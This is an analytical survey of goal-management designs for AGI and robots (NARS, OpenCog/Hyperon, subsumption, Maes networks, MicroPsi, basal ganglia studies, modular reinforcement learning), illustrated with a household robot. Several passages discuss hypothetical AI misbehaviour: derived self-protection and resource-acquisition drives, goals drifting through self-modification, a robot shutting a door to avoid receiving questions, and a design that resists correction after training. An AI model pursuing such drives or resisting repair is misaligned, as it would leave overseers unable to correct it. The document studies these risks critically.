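Suppose the robot derives the subgoal "the doorway is clear" while trying to reach the kitchen. A goal stack would remove this subgoal when the errand ended. NARS treats it as an independent goal that competes for attention with all the others, including its parent. If clearing the doorway helps with many errands, the goal gains evidence and priority of its own. The robot may then remove a baby gate from the doorway even when it has no errand in the kitchen.

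Wang's book section *The self-organization of goals* uses the term "goal alienation" for cases in which a derived goal becomes largely unrelated to its parent goal, or even works against it. The idea builds on the psychologist Gordon Allport's "functional autonomy" of motives, in which something people first do as a means becomes an end in itself. Wang would allow alienation because tracking every derivation would use too much of the system's limited resources, and because a derived goal may still be useful after its parent is gone, if other goals need it or will need it later. He also thinks alienation explains much of what people admire in one another, such as doing science or playing music for its own sake.

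*Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (Wang, 2012) presents the same view. An online discussion, *[link] Pei Wang*, reproduces its main conclusions. Wang concludes that an AGI should have many separately specified goals, some vague and only partly achievable. These goals will often conflict, and the system cannot consult all of them for each decision or keep a full record of where they came from. Except in highly simplified situations, nothing guarantees that the derived goals will be logically consistent with the input goals.

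Wang considers this unavoidable. A system could know that its derived goals served the original ones only if it could foresee the consequences of its actions, and it can't do that with limited knowledge. He therefore rejects Yudkowsky's hope for an AI whose goals can be known to stay stable through many self-modifications. He accepts Steve Omohundro's argument that an AGI would probably derive goals of protecting itself and acquiring resources, whatever its input goals were. But he thinks the solution is to stop such goals from becoming dominant, since the system would also have other goals to consider.

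A robot whose beliefs may be false can always derive a goal that harms its parent goal, even if it has a single supergoal. But this doesn't mean the robot has to lose track of where its goals came from. It could record the parents of its twenty strongest goals and check each night whether each goal still served its parent. Wang considers a system that derives only goals it can prove consistent with the original ones, and he dismisses it as no more intelligent than a conventional program. His argument does not rule out a nightly check, which would require much less than proof.

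One reader in the online discussion objected to the idea of vague goals, arguing that formally definable goals are precise by definition and that any vagueness lies in how well they match a person's description of them. This is a fair point about notation, since "The room is tidy" is an exact expression in NARS with an exact desire-value. However, the robot also has to work out which arrangements of toys count as tidy, using beliefs that are incomplete and keep changing, so the person's description isn't the only source of vagueness. The objection also doesn't affect the claim about inconsistency, because two precise goals can conflict. Another reader asked whether Wang thought inconsistent goals were inevitable or desirable. His account of alienation suggests he thought they were both.

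### Goal nodes in Novamente and OpenCog

Goertzel's systems spread attention through a network. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) traces their history from Webmind (1997–2001) through Novamente (2001–2008) and OpenCog (2008–2021) to OpenCog Hyperon. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes Hyperon as mostly a redesign from the ground up that keeps similar cognitive principles.

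In Novamente, each goal is a node in the same network as the system's other knowledge. OpenCog's version is the Atomspace, a weighted hypergraph (a network in which one link can join more than two nodes). Goertzel and Monroe (2017) explain in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence* that facts, procedures and goals can all take this form. Attention diffuses through the network as each active node passes some of it to its neighbours. OpenCog connects goals with actions through rules of the form "(context and procedure) implies goal". For the household robot, one rule might be that if somebody asks about the oven and the robot reads the dial aloud, the person will know the answer.

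Goertzel wrote in 2002 that Novamente could imitate a strict hierarchy by keeping the top goal highly active and favouring "inheritance" links, which mark other goals as special cases of the top goal.

Suppose the top goal is "serve the household". In every cycle the robot tops up this node to 100 units of attention, and the node passes on 40 of them in proportion to the strength of its links. If the link to answering has strength 3 and the link to tidying has strength 1, answering gets 30 units and tidying gets 10. Charging gets nothing. Then the robot learns that it can't serve anyone with a flat battery and forms a link of strength 4 to charging. The 40 units now divide into 15 for answering, 5 for tidying and 20 for charging, so charging becomes the most active subgoal without anyone ranking it.

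Unlike in Yudkowsky's strict hierarchy, the charging goal could also get attention from other sources, for example directly from the battery sensor. With enough of this attention, charging could dominate the robot's behaviour even without a link to "serve the household". The design therefore imitates a strict hierarchy only while the top goal supplies more attention than all other sources combined.

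Selecting is again the most central job. In a 2021 paper, Goertzel describes a practical mind as a decision system that chooses actions to serve goals of the whole organism, such as joy, growth and choice. Weighing and maintaining depend on the flow of attention, although a designer who gives one node extra attention does much of the weighing. There seems to be no published test of whether the recipe produces a reliable hierarchy. Goertzel presented it in a rough first draft of a book section, where he admitted that his team was very far from understanding Novamente's dynamics well enough to settle such questions. He later wrote that the prototyping experiments with all these systems were meant mostly to improve understanding of AGI, and less to achieve impressive practical results.

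### Motivation in Hyperon

Current work on Hyperon gives motivation a more definite structure. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, 2026) proposes a design for agents that mainly talk, combining MetaMo, a mathematical framework for motivation, with OpenPsi, an older model in which needs influence how an agent thinks. The agent has needs such as competence, reducing uncertainty, nurturing and legitimacy (staying within ethical and safety limits). It tries to keep each need within an acceptable range, so it does not pursue any of them without limit. The urge to attend to a need grows as the need gets further from its target, and can rise sharply when the gap is large.

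These urges first set the agent's general style of thinking, for example how fast and how focused it is. Only then does the agent interpret the situation and draw up a list of possible acts, such as asking a question, searching the literature or staying silent. It scores each act *a* by

Score(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ · (Πⱼ Cᵢⱼ(a))^(1/pᵢ) · Πₖ (1 − Dᵢₖ(a))

where wᵢ is the weight of goal *i*, the C terms are the pᵢ considerations in favour of the act, and the D terms are objections to it. Two considerations of 0.9 and 0.4 combine to give 0.6, a little less than their ordinary average of 0.65, so a strong point does not fully hide a weak one. A single objection of 0.9 then reduces the 0.6 to 0.06.

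Mikeda and Goertzel say that this gives serious objections something like a veto, especially objections about safety or legitimacy. But in the formula as written, an objection reduces only its own goal's part of the score. If an act is illegitimate but very comforting, an objection under legitimacy doesn't reduce the act's score for nurturing. To block the act, the designers would have to enter the same objection under every goal or add a separate rule.

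After scoring, the agent combines a quick reaction to the most urgent need with a slower assessment of all its goals. In one worked example, a distressed student opens a conversation. The quick reaction is to show empathy, the slower assessment leads to empathy followed by a breathing exercise, and the agent chooses the latter.

A "governor" then limits how far the agent's motivational state can move in one cycle:

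xₜ₊₁ = (1 − α)xₜ + αx*

Here xₜ is the present state, x* is the state that the rest of the process proposes, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Two "overgoals" set α. Individuation, the aim of remaining the same agent, lowers it, and transcendence, the aim of growing into something new, raises it. With α at 0.2, the state moves a fifth of the remaining distance to x* each cycle. That smooths out sudden changes, but if x* stays fixed, the state covers 67% of the original distance in five cycles. The governor can therefore slow a lasting change in motivation without preventing it.

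This design is more centralised than NARS, since one scoring procedure selects the act and one governor controls how quickly motives change. Generating acts is more widely shared, because stored patterns, logical inference, memory and a language model all suggest them. Mikeda and Goertzel state that they have not built or validated a complete system. They also have not completed the proof connecting the scoring rule to MetaMo's stability condition. That condition is roughly that two similar motivational states should become more similar after each update.

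*About MeTTaMo (Motivational framework)*, a notice on the Hyperon forum, announces public code for MetaMo, so outsiders could begin to test it. Ordinary people can also talk to a working Hyperon agent, OmegaClaw. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel describes how one such agent read a mathematical paper on honesty, compared it with its own past behaviour and modified itself accordingly. This anecdote comes from the project's leader and shows little about how the agent would handle conflicting goals over time.

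### Can goals be separated from the system?

The two overgoals come from a more radical idea, David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas's theory of "open-ended intelligence", in which intelligence is a process of self-organisation and growth in close contact with a changing environment. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, contrasts this theory with the picture of an AI as a reward-maximiser, which he attributes to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. He concludes that people have mistaken the dangers of maximising reward for dangers of AI in general.

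Goertzel's *Open-Ended Motivations for AGIs, Humans and Beyond* applies the theory to goals. A standard reward-maximiser's reward function is separate from the system pursuing it, so one can imagine attaching any goal to any intelligence. This is how people arrive at the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary superintelligence whose only goal is to fill the universe with paperclips. An open-ended system's definitions of rewards and actions are part of its own knowledge, and it can revise them by thinking. Its deepest aim is to maintain itself as an individual while growing into something its present self could not understand.

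The two halves of this aim conflict, so Goertzel suggests reasoning about them in paraconsistent logic, which allows a statement to be both true and false without making every other statement true. He argues that such a system would never turn the universe into paperclips, because it would destroy itself in the process. He accepts that people can often identify its goals in hindsight but generally cannot predict which goals it will seem to have after its next transformation.

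Bostrom's side can reply directly with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The thesis allows for some exceptions (a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long), but a desire to make paperclips is not an obvious one. A paperclip maximiser would have good reason to preserve and improve itself until the last stage, since it could make more paperclips that way. Goertzel concedes that such a machine may be possible. He would class it as a rogue physical process, like an atom bomb, rather than a general intelligence, but that would not make it any less dangerous.

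Goertzel's own designs also suggest that goals are at least partly separable from the systems that pursue them. Nothing in the 2002 recipe depends on what the top node represents, so a designer could use it for paperclips as easily as for Friendliness. In the 2026 architecture, individuation and transcendence are explicit variables that a programmer can read, as Mikeda and Goertzel intend, and presumably change. Goertzel's argument is more convincing about what happens later, since a designer may be able to choose a goal freely at the start, but the goal can still drift once the system rewrites its own knowledge.

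## Competition between drives and behaviours

Goals in NARS and OpenCog compete for attention, and a shared rule then turns the winning goals into actions. Components can also compete directly for control of a robot's wheels. Roboticists tried this in the 1980s, partly because robots that planned each move from a central model of the world were slow and coped badly with change.

### Brooks's layers

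In 1986 the roboticist Rodney Brooks introduced the subsumption architecture, which builds a robot's behaviour out of layers. Each layer receives sensor readings and sends commands towards the motors. The bottom layer might only steer the robot away from obstacles. Once that works, the designer adds a second layer, such as one for wandering, and leaves the first in place.

A higher layer can suppress a lower layer's signal, replacing it with its own for a fixed time, or inhibit an output, blocking it without replacing it. The lower layer keeps running and regains control when the interference stops. In Brooks's robot, the wandering layer picked a new heading about every ten seconds, corrected it for nearby obstacles and substituted the result for the bottom layer's steering.

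The household robot could have four layers: avoiding obstacles at the bottom, then tidying, answering and charging. When the battery runs low, the charging layer replaces the lower layers' steering commands and the robot drives to its dock. No part stores the goal "be on the charger" or compares the need to charge with the need to tidy, so this design is fully distributed. It also fails gracefully, because the robot still avoids the furniture if the tidying layer crashes.

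The drawback is that the designer sets all the priorities in advance. The charging layer sits above the answering layer, so a robot whose battery is just below its trigger level will always charge before answering a question about a hot oven. If the designer swaps the two layers, the robot will answer questions until its battery dies.

### Maes's network

In 1989 the computer scientist Pattie Maes described a network in which the order of priorities can change from moment to moment. Its components are modules, each with a list of conditions it needs, a list of conditions it brings about and a list of conditions it undoes. For the household robot, part of the network might look like this:

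| Module | Needs | Brings about | Undoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a toy | robot in living room | toys tidy | – |
| Drive to the kitchen | – | robot in kitchen | robot in living room, robot at dock |
| Read the dial and answer | robot in kitchen | question answered | – |
| Drive to the dock | – | robot at dock | robot in living room, robot in kitchen |
| Charge | robot at dock | battery charged | – |

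Every module has an activation level. A module receives activation from the situation when a condition it needs is true, and from a goal when it would achieve that goal. Goals the robot has already achieved take activation away from any module that would undo them.

The modules also affect one another. A module that cannot run yet sends activation back to modules that could supply the missing condition. A module that can run sends activation forward to modules that its effects would enable. Each module inhibits any other module that would undo one of its own conditions that is already met.

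When the person asks about the oven, the goal "question answered" activates "read the dial and answer". The robot is not in the kitchen, so that module passes activation back to "drive to the kitchen", which can run. Meanwhile, "pick up a toy" inhibits both driving modules, because either would take the robot out of the living room. If "drive to the kitchen" still gathers enough activation, the robot goes. Once it arrives, "read the dial and answer" inhibits "drive to the dock", so the robot tends to finish the errand before it charges, carrying out a two-step plan that no component contained.

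At each cycle, the network rescales the activation levels to keep their average constant. It then runs the most active module whose conditions are all met and whose activation exceeds a threshold. If no module qualifies, the threshold drops by a tenth and activation continues to spread. The weighing takes place throughout the network, but the network is only partly distributed because it has explicit goals and a single rule that selects the module to run.

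A designer can tune the network with a few global settings. More activation from goals makes the robot more single-minded, and more activation from the situation makes it more opportunistic. But in the 1989 version a goal is either present or absent, so the goal of recharging has the same influence when the battery is at 2% as when it is at 20%.

### Needs and the selection threshold

MicroPsi, an architecture by the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, is based on needs that vary in degree. It builds on the Psi theory of the psychologist Dietrich Dörner, which also underlies the OpenPsi model that Mikeda and Goertzel used. Faudemay (2016), in *AGI and reflexivity*, lists three groups of needs in Bach's approach: needs of existence, such as energy and computing power; social needs, such as communication; and epistemic needs, which concern new knowledge. When the system does not satisfy a need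 well enough, this creates a goal with a higher or lower priority.

Faudemay suggests that this may spare designers the problems of defining goals directly, but some remain, since designers still have to choose the needs and decide how much each one matters.

In MicroPsi, a shortfall produces an urge, and urges give rise to motives that compete for control. A motive's strength depends on how pressing the need is and how likely the system is to satisfy it. In simplified form,

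m = w × d × p

where *w* is the weight of the need, *d* is its shortfall on a scale from 0 to 1, and *p* is the chance of success. The strongest motive wins, but the motive already in control gets a bonus, called the selection threshold. A rival has to beat it by more than this amount.

Without the bonus, the household robot would keep switching between charging and tidying. Suppose charging has a weight of 0.7 and a 90% chance of success. With the battery at 20%, its strength is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504. Tidying stays at 0.5 because the children keep bringing out more toys. The robot drives to the dock, gains 1% of charge, leaves for the toys, loses that 1% on the way and turns round. The selection threshold makes the robot leave the dock at a higher battery level than the one at which it returns.

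| Selection threshold | Robot leaves the dock at | Robot returns at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 37% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 52% | never |

A threshold of 0.1 gives the robot a sensible but slightly risky routine. At 0.2, charging would need a strength above 0.7 to interrupt the tidying, but with these numbers it cannot exceed 0.63, even with a flat battery, so the robot would tidy until it ran out of power. A designer could avoid this by making the urge to charge rise steeply when the battery is nearly empty, or by lowering the threshold in emergencies. MicroPsi has an adjustable threshold, which helps, but some other part of the system then has to set it well.

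### The case for a central switch

If every component can inhibit every other, the strongest can suppress the rest without a central switch, but this design needs many links. Each of the *n* components must link to the other *n* − 1, for a total of *n*(*n* − 1) links. With a central switch, each component needs one link to submit its bid and another to receive permission, for a total of 2*n*. For 100 components, the first design needs 9,900 links and the second needs 200. Adding another component takes 200 more links in the first design and two in the second.

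Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999) argued in *The Basal Ganglia* that a selection problem arises whenever two or more systems compete for the same limited resource, and that, from an engineering standpoint, architectures with a central switch have significant advantages in solving it. They proposed that vertebrates evolved such a switch in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain.

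The wiring argument is strongest against full mutual inhibition, which few designers would choose for 100 components. Brooks's layers need far fewer links because their ranking is fixed, and Maes's modules inhibit each other only where their conditions clash. A single shared inhibitor could also select one component, using about 200 links. Each component would excite the inhibitor, which would dampen them all equally until only the strongest stayed active. The inhibitor is central in the wiring but has no information about which component should win. The number of links therefore supports having a shared connection point more than having a central part that makes decisions.

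The basal ganglia seem to select actions mainly by releasing them from inhibition. According to Frost-Nylén, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *The Basal Ganglia Downstream Control of Action*, the basal ganglia's output neurons are active even at rest and inhibit a number of specific motor centres. To release one of these centres, the brain inhibits the output neurons that inhibit it. The striatum, which sends signals to these output neurons, has separate modules for the forelimbs, hindlimbs and trunk. Frost-Nylén and colleagues conclude that the basic organisation is the same in all vertebrates. An animal can't graze and flee at once, and a 2023 review, *Separation of Channels Subserving Approach and Avoidance/Escape*, gives energy balance and defence as examples of systems that might compete for this kind of access.

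Coizet and Ambroggi (2024), in *Subcortical Contribution to the Role of the Basal Ganglia in Action Selection*, call it widely accepted that the basal ganglia have an underlying role in basic selection. How they perform this role is less settled. Humphries (2025), in *The Computational Bottleneck of Basal Ganglia Output*, points out that output neurons often become more active during behaviour, whereas the simple theory that they act as a brake predicts only decreases. These output neurons are also far fewer than the neurons in the regions they control. Humphries proposes that each output neuron sets the weight of a fixed pattern of influence on its targets, so that the combined output can shape a movement as well as permit it.

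Prescott, Gonzalez and colleagues (2006), in *A robot model of the basal ganglia*, tested the idea that these structures act as a central switch by letting a model of them control a robot. The robot selected actions effectively under a wide range of sensory and motivational conditions. When several strong demands arrived together, however, its behaviour partly disintegrated, in ways that resembled animals with conflicting motivations. A central switch therefore does not guarantee a clean choice, and it is least reliable when strong demands compete, which is when a household robot would most need it.

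Even if the basal ganglia were a perfect switch, they would centralise only selection, one of the five jobs of goal management. The system would still be partly distributed, because the hunger, fear and sight of food that determine the bids come from elsewhere.

The neuroscientist Paul Cisek argues that many brain regions select an action together, rather than one structure selecting it. In his account, the brain begins preparing several possible actions at once, and these compete in many regions that exchange signals. One region may favour an action because the target is close, another because it promises more food. The basal ganglia contribute to the competition along with other parts of the brain. A decision occurs when the regions have influenced each other until they favour the same action, which Cisek calls a distributed consensus. In the household robot, the decision to visit the kitchen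 would be complete when the steering, hearing and battery components all favoured going there, without any component signalling that a decision had been made.

### Thirst and choice in the mouse brain

Three recording studies help show how widely motivation and choice are spread through the brain. Allen, Chen and colleagues, in *Thirst regulates motivated behavior through modulation of brainwide neural population dynamics* (2019), show how much influence one small group of neurons can have. They trained 21 thirsty mice to lick a spout for water after one odour and to ignore another. A mouse typically completed about 226 trials before it was sated and stopped responding, and the experimenters then recorded several dozen more. Altogether they recorded 23,881 neurons in 34 brain regions.

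In thirsty mice, the water odour set off activity that spread to every recorded region within about 300 milliseconds, before the first lick at 860 milliseconds. In sated mice, the same odour produced only a brief response in many regions. Thirst also affected neural activity before any odour arrived, as the resting activity of 35% of the neurons changed when the mice went from thirsty to sated.

The researchers then took seven of these or similar mice, waited until they were sated, and used light to stimulate thirst-sensing neurons in the subfornical organ, a small brain structure. The mice began to lick again, and responded to the water odour on 94% of trials, compared with 97% when they were actually thirsty. Of the neurons whose resting activity had fallen as the mice drank, 67% became more active again, and 71% of those whose activity had risen became less active. When the stimulation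 ended, the mice again behaved as if sated.

This is good evidence that a single drive can set the motivational state of a whole brain from one place. It is weaker evidence for a central switch, because the mice had only one need to satisfy and the stimulated neurons did not choose between actions. The effect was also incomplete. A statistical decoder using activity from the medial prefrontal and retrosplenial cortex still classified the stimulated mice as sated, perhaps because these regions had information about how much the mice had drunk. The mice licked anyway, so the behaviour did not require every region to be in the same state. But the decoder result rests on one to three recordings per region, and Allen and colleagues caution that most of the widespread activity may not be necessary for the task.

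A later study, *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* (2023), examined mice that were both hungry and thirsty, a situation closer to the household robot's. Their choices were persistent but partly random. Recordings suggested coordinated changes in activity across many brain regions, both while the mice were engaged in the task and between those periods. A selection threshold would produce this persistence, but so could a network that settles into one state and needs a large disturbance to leave it.

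The main evidence on the distributed side comes from *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025), which reports results from the International Brain Laboratory collaboration. Twelve laboratories trained 139 mice on the same task. A pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, sometimes too faint to see, and the mouse had to turn a wheel to bring it to the centre. The pattern appeared more often on one side for 20 to 100 trials at a time, so the mice could improve their guesses by keeping track of which side was more likely. They chose correctly on 81% of trials overall, and on 59% of trials in which no pattern was visible.

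The laboratories inserted 699 probes into 279 brain areas and recorded 621,733 units (single neurons or mixed signals from several), of which 75,708 met the standard for well-isolated neurons. They looked for signs of the coming choice in the last 100 milliseconds before the wheel moved. About 4% of neurons differed in activity between left and right choices after the analysis controlled for the position of the pattern and the recent bias. These neurons were scattered through the cortex, thalamus, midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum. Some of the earliest signals arose almost simultaneously in the thalamus and the cortex, and some of the strongest were in the midbrain and hindbrain.

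Meshulam and colleagues conclude that the data rule out a model in which only a limited set of systems produces a given behaviour, which seems too strong a conclusion to draw from recordings alone. They also say that the data cannot determine whether the different systems make specific contributions to forming or carrying out the decision, and they cite earlier experiments in which silencing a region that carried decision signals had little effect on behaviour. Even a central switch would cause choice signals to appear in many places, because every region that helps to carry out a movement has to receive the outcome. The decoder found some of the clearest choice signals in the substantia nigra pars reticulata, an output station of the basal ganglia. The map fits Cisek's account well, but it does not exclude the one by Redgrave and colleagues. To distinguish between the two accounts, experimenters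 would need to disable particular regions during the decision and see which ones the mouse needs.

Neither the thirst study nor the brain map shows how to build a machine. Brains have to grow their connections, which take up space and use energy, but a program can find the largest of 100 bids with 99 comparisons, so the wiring argument is much weaker for software. The mice also chose between two responses, over sessions of a few hundred trials. A household robot has to handle errands that take hours and depend on one another, and nobody measured whether the mice's brains would produce consistent goals at that scale.

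### Are competing goals safer?

In *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System*, Muraven (2017) argues that machines should imitate human motivation because goal conflict makes such motivation safer. He proposes an agent with several independent goals that compete simultaneously. The agent drops a goal when it has satisfied it or makes too little progress, and it switches when something in its surroundings signals a more important goal. Its suppression of competing goals also weakens through fatigue the longer it lasts, so the agent eventually turns to something else even if the current task is going well.

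Such an agent would be unlikely to pursue only one aim, as the paperclip maximiser does. Muraven writes that "there simply is not one goal to misspecify", and that if one of many goals is badly described, the others limit the damage. He adds that the design already works in people and that an agent starting from human goals should stay close to human values. He accepts that the agent would be less efficient, easily distracted and prone to giving up. It might also keep undoing its progress on one goal by pursuing another, like the household robot shuttling between the dock and the toys.

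Muraven did not build such an agent, and competition limits a bad goal only under certain conditions. A drive with a high enough weight and a need that never goes away can win almost every contest, as tidying did when the selection threshold was 0.2. Fatigue helps only if it builds up faster than the drive does. Human motivation has a similar weakness, since addiction can dominate a person's life for years.

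Competition between goals also limits damage less than it seems to, because a goal that wins outright controls the whole robot. If the robot has ten goals and a badly specified one controls it for a tenth of the time, the robot still pursues that goal for 2.4 hours a day, and it can throw out a child's drawings in a minute. Averaging, as in designs that add up the values of separate learners, would limit a bad goal more directly, but Muraven describes a system that selects one goal and inhibits the rest.

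A winning drive can also affect later contests, because while it controls the wheels it influences what the other components sense next. A robot that learns from experience might find that it gets more tidying done with the kitchen door shut, because its microphone then picks up fewer questions. The goal of answering questions would keep the same weight but would rarely receive the input it needs to compete.

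Muraven allows that the module that resolves conflicts could contain ethical rules that override every other goal, either programmed in or taught during training. These would protect people from a runaway drive, but they bring back a dedicated mechanism that controls the other parts, and designers could misspecify the rules as easily as any single goal. Muraven's own example is an agent trained so thoroughly never to hurt a human that it cannot give an injection.

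Fixing such an error would be difficult. Muraven expects that changing or removing a goal after training would probably cause the whole system to fail catastrophically, because its behaviour depends on how all the goals interact. He presents this resistance to change as part of the design's stability. If a household robot kept shutting the kitchen door, the only safe repair might be to train a new robot.

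## Adding up the values of separate learners

Modular reinforcement learning gives every component some influence over every choice, whereas in Muraven's agent the losing goals have no influence until the next contest. Each component learns how valuable each action is for its own need, and an arbiter adds up these values and picks the action with the highest total.

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. After each action the program receives a reward, a number that measures how good the result was, and it learns to collect as much reward as it can over time. Choosing actions by the next reward alone works poorly. The household robot earns nothing for driving to the dock until it arrives, so if it looked only one step ahead, it would have no reason to set off.

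The program therefore learns Q-values. Q(s,a) is the total reward it can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then keeps choosing actions in some particular way. Designers usually discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. With γ at 0.5, a reward of 10 two steps later adds 2.5 to the Q-value.

### One learner for each need

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, described a simple way to divide this learning among several components, each with its own reward. The household robot might have a battery learner, which gets a reward for charging, and a tidying learner, which gets a reward for putting toys away. The method works as follows:

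1. Each learner *j* gives the arbiter its Q-value, Qⱼ(s,a), for every available action.
2. The arbiter adds up the learners' values for each action and picks the action with the highest sum. Now and then it picks at random, so that the robot also tries other actions.
3. The robot acts and reaches a new situation, s′. Each learner receives its own reward, rⱼ.
4. The arbiter picks the next action, a′, in the same way.
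5. Each learner adjusts its value for the first action, and the robot carries out a′.

Each learner submits a number for every action because a simple recommendation would leave out how much it values the alternatives. Suppose one route is worth 10 to the battery learner and nothing to the tidying learner, a second is worth the reverse, and a third is worth 6 to each. If each learner named only its favourite, neither would name the third route. When the values are added, the third route has the highest total, with 12 compared to 10 for each of the others.

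### The illusion of control

To adjust a value in step 5, a learner estimates how much reward will follow from the new situation. Q-learning, a standard method, calculates this estimate as if the robot will always take the action that is best for that learner's own reward from then on. This is reasonable when a single learner controls the robot, but here the arbiter chooses the actions.

Suppose the robot can take one of two routes, and there is no discounting. Route A leads to a room where it can either charge, which gives 10 to the battery learner, or tidy, which gives 10 to the tidying learner, but not both. Route B gives 6 to each learner.

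With Q-learning, the battery learner values route A at 10, as if the robot will charge in the room, and the tidying learner also values A at 10, as if the robot will tidy there. The arbiter therefore picks A, which totals 20, over B, which totals 12. Once in the room, the robot can collect only 10. More experience doesn't correct the mistake, because each learner bases its value for A on the best it could get in the room, whatever the robot actually does there.

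Russell and Zimdars's remedy is Sarsa (short for state, action, reward, state, action), a method in which each learner updates on the action the robot actually takes next. If the robot always charges in the room, the battery learner values A at 10 and the tidying learner values it at 0. If the robot charges half the time, each learner values A at 5 on average. The total is 10 in both cases, so the arbiter picks B.

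| Route and method | Battery learner | Tidying learner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, Q-learning | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A, Sarsa (robot charges in the room) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B, either method | 6 | 6 | 12 |

*Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits Russell and Zimdars with the term "illusion of control" for this mistake, and also mentions an "attractor phenomenon". The same room can illustrate the attractor phenomenon if the robot can also wait there. Under Q-learning, waiting is worth 10 to each learner, because the robot could still charge or tidy afterwards. The total for waiting is therefore 20, against 10 for charging or tidying. The robot waits, and the same calculation makes it wait again at each later step, so neither learner ever gets the reward of 10 it expects.

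### When adding up gives the best behaviour

A Sarsa learner adjusts its value by the rule

Qⱼ(s,a) ← Qⱼ(s,a) + α[rⱼ + γQⱼ(s′,a′) − Qⱼ(s,a)]

where α, the learning rate, is between 0 and 1. The bracket contains the difference between the learner's new estimate and its old one. Q-learning uses the same rule, except that the highest of the learner's own values in s′ replaces Qⱼ(s′,a′).

If *r* is the sum of the learners' rewards and *Q* is the sum of their values, adding up all the Sarsa updates gives

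Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

This is the same update a single Sarsa learner would make if it received all the rewards. The arbiter also picks the actions this single learner would pick, so the group learns the same behaviour. Q-learning breaks this equivalence because each learner takes its own maximum before the arbiter adds the values. In the room, the separate maxima add up to 20, but no single action is worth more than 10.

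Russell and Zimdars conclude that a group of Sarsa learners reaches the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that is best for the total reward, provided the usual conditions for Sarsa hold. In the standard case, there are finitely many situations and actions, and each learner keeps a separate value for every combination. The robot has to keep trying every action in every situation while gradually making fewer random choices, and α has to shrink at a suitable rate. Exploration matters even with only two routes. If every value starts at zero and the robot tries A first, it may learn that A is worth 10 and never discover that B is worth 12.

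The learners also have to use the same α and γ for their updates to add up exactly. The designer's aim has to be a sum of separate rewards, and some aims aren't. For example, one shoe is worth less than half as much as a pair, so separate learners for the left and right shoes would overvalue finding only one. The designer would need another learner for the pair.

Separate learners may have less to learn. Suppose the battery has 10 levels and each of 20 toys is either on the floor or in its box. A single learner has to distinguish more than ten million situations. The battery learner would need to distinguish only 10 if it could ignore the toys, but they influence where the arbiter sends the robot, and a Sarsa learner has to take this into account to estimate its own future rewards. Russell and Zimdars claim only that in some cases the learners can use much simpler descriptions of the situation.

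### One learner against four

*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2023) compares groups of learners that each handled one need with single learners that handled every need. In various simulated environments, the groups explored without any special incentive, coped well when the environment changed, and continued to perform well as the number of needs grew. The team reported an earlier version of the experiment in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022).

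In the 2022 version, the simulated agent moved around a grid with four resources, each concentrated at a different corner of a square ten steps wide. It had four internal levels, comparable to blood sugar or body water, and had to keep each at 5. The levels started at 0.5 and fell by 0.004 per step, but each rose when the agent reached its matching resource. The agent saw only the three-by-three block of squares around it and started in the middle of the grid, where there was almost nothing to see. It had 30,000 steps to learn, without being reset.

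One type of agent used a single neural network. The other used four smaller networks, one for each level, and added up their Q-values to choose an action. Both types had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters, and every network received the same information.

Dulberg and colleagues varied how long the agents initially explored at random. The single learner did better with longer exploration. The four learners needed almost none, and they matched or beat the best single learners even when they made random choices only 1% of the time from the second step onwards. The researchers suggest that each learner explores while the others are in control. When the thirst learner takes the agent to water, the hunger learner also learns what is there.

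In another test, halfway through training, the researchers fixed the fourth level at 20, a value the agents had never encountered. The single learner became worse at controlling the other three levels and did not clearly recover, while the four learners kept them steady.

The way the researchers calculated reward may explain part of this result. The single learner's reward was the reduction in

D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

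where dᵢ is the distance of level *i* from 5. Each separate learner's reward was the reduction in its own dᵢ². Suppose the first three levels are each 1 away from their target, and the agent corrects one of them. The separate learner for that level gets a reward of 1, wherever the fourth level is. The single learner gets about 0.32 if the fourth level is on target, but only 0.002 if it is stuck at 20, because the distance of 15 dominates the formula. The intervention therefore removed most of the single learner's incentive to look after the other levels. A fairer comparison would give the single learner the sum of the separate rewards, as in Q-decomposition.

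The 2022 experiment also did not test Russell and Zimdars's remedy, since the four networks used Q-learning. The illusion of control probably did little harm there, because γ was 0.5, the value that had worked best for the single learner. A reward four steps later counted for only a sixteenth of its full value. The agent could also walk back from any corner, so it could usually recover from a wrong turn. A household robot whose errands last for hours would need a γ much closer to 1, and its learners' false assumptions about later choices would matter more.

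The 2023 study seems to have no published replication. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review, presents it as evidence that separate learners improve efficiency in complex environments. The closest later experiments use different designs. *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (2025), for example, tests several value learners on a series of changing tasks, but the learners are variants of one algorithm and do not specialise in separate needs.

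*Safe Learning in Humans and Machines* (Mahajan, 2025) combined several value functions to make exploration safer and found a trade-off between safety and efficiency. This is a reason to be cautious about exploration that arises from competing needs. A household robot that explored as freely as the agent on the grid might fall down the stairs.

### Bids and averages

Two designs from 2026 combine the components' demands without adding up Q-values. In *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, each objective has its own policy, and the policies bid at regular intervals for the right to act. Each bid reflects how urgent the situation is for that policy's objective. This design allows the number of objectives to change after training, but the winning policy acts alone, so the agent may miss a compromise such as route B.

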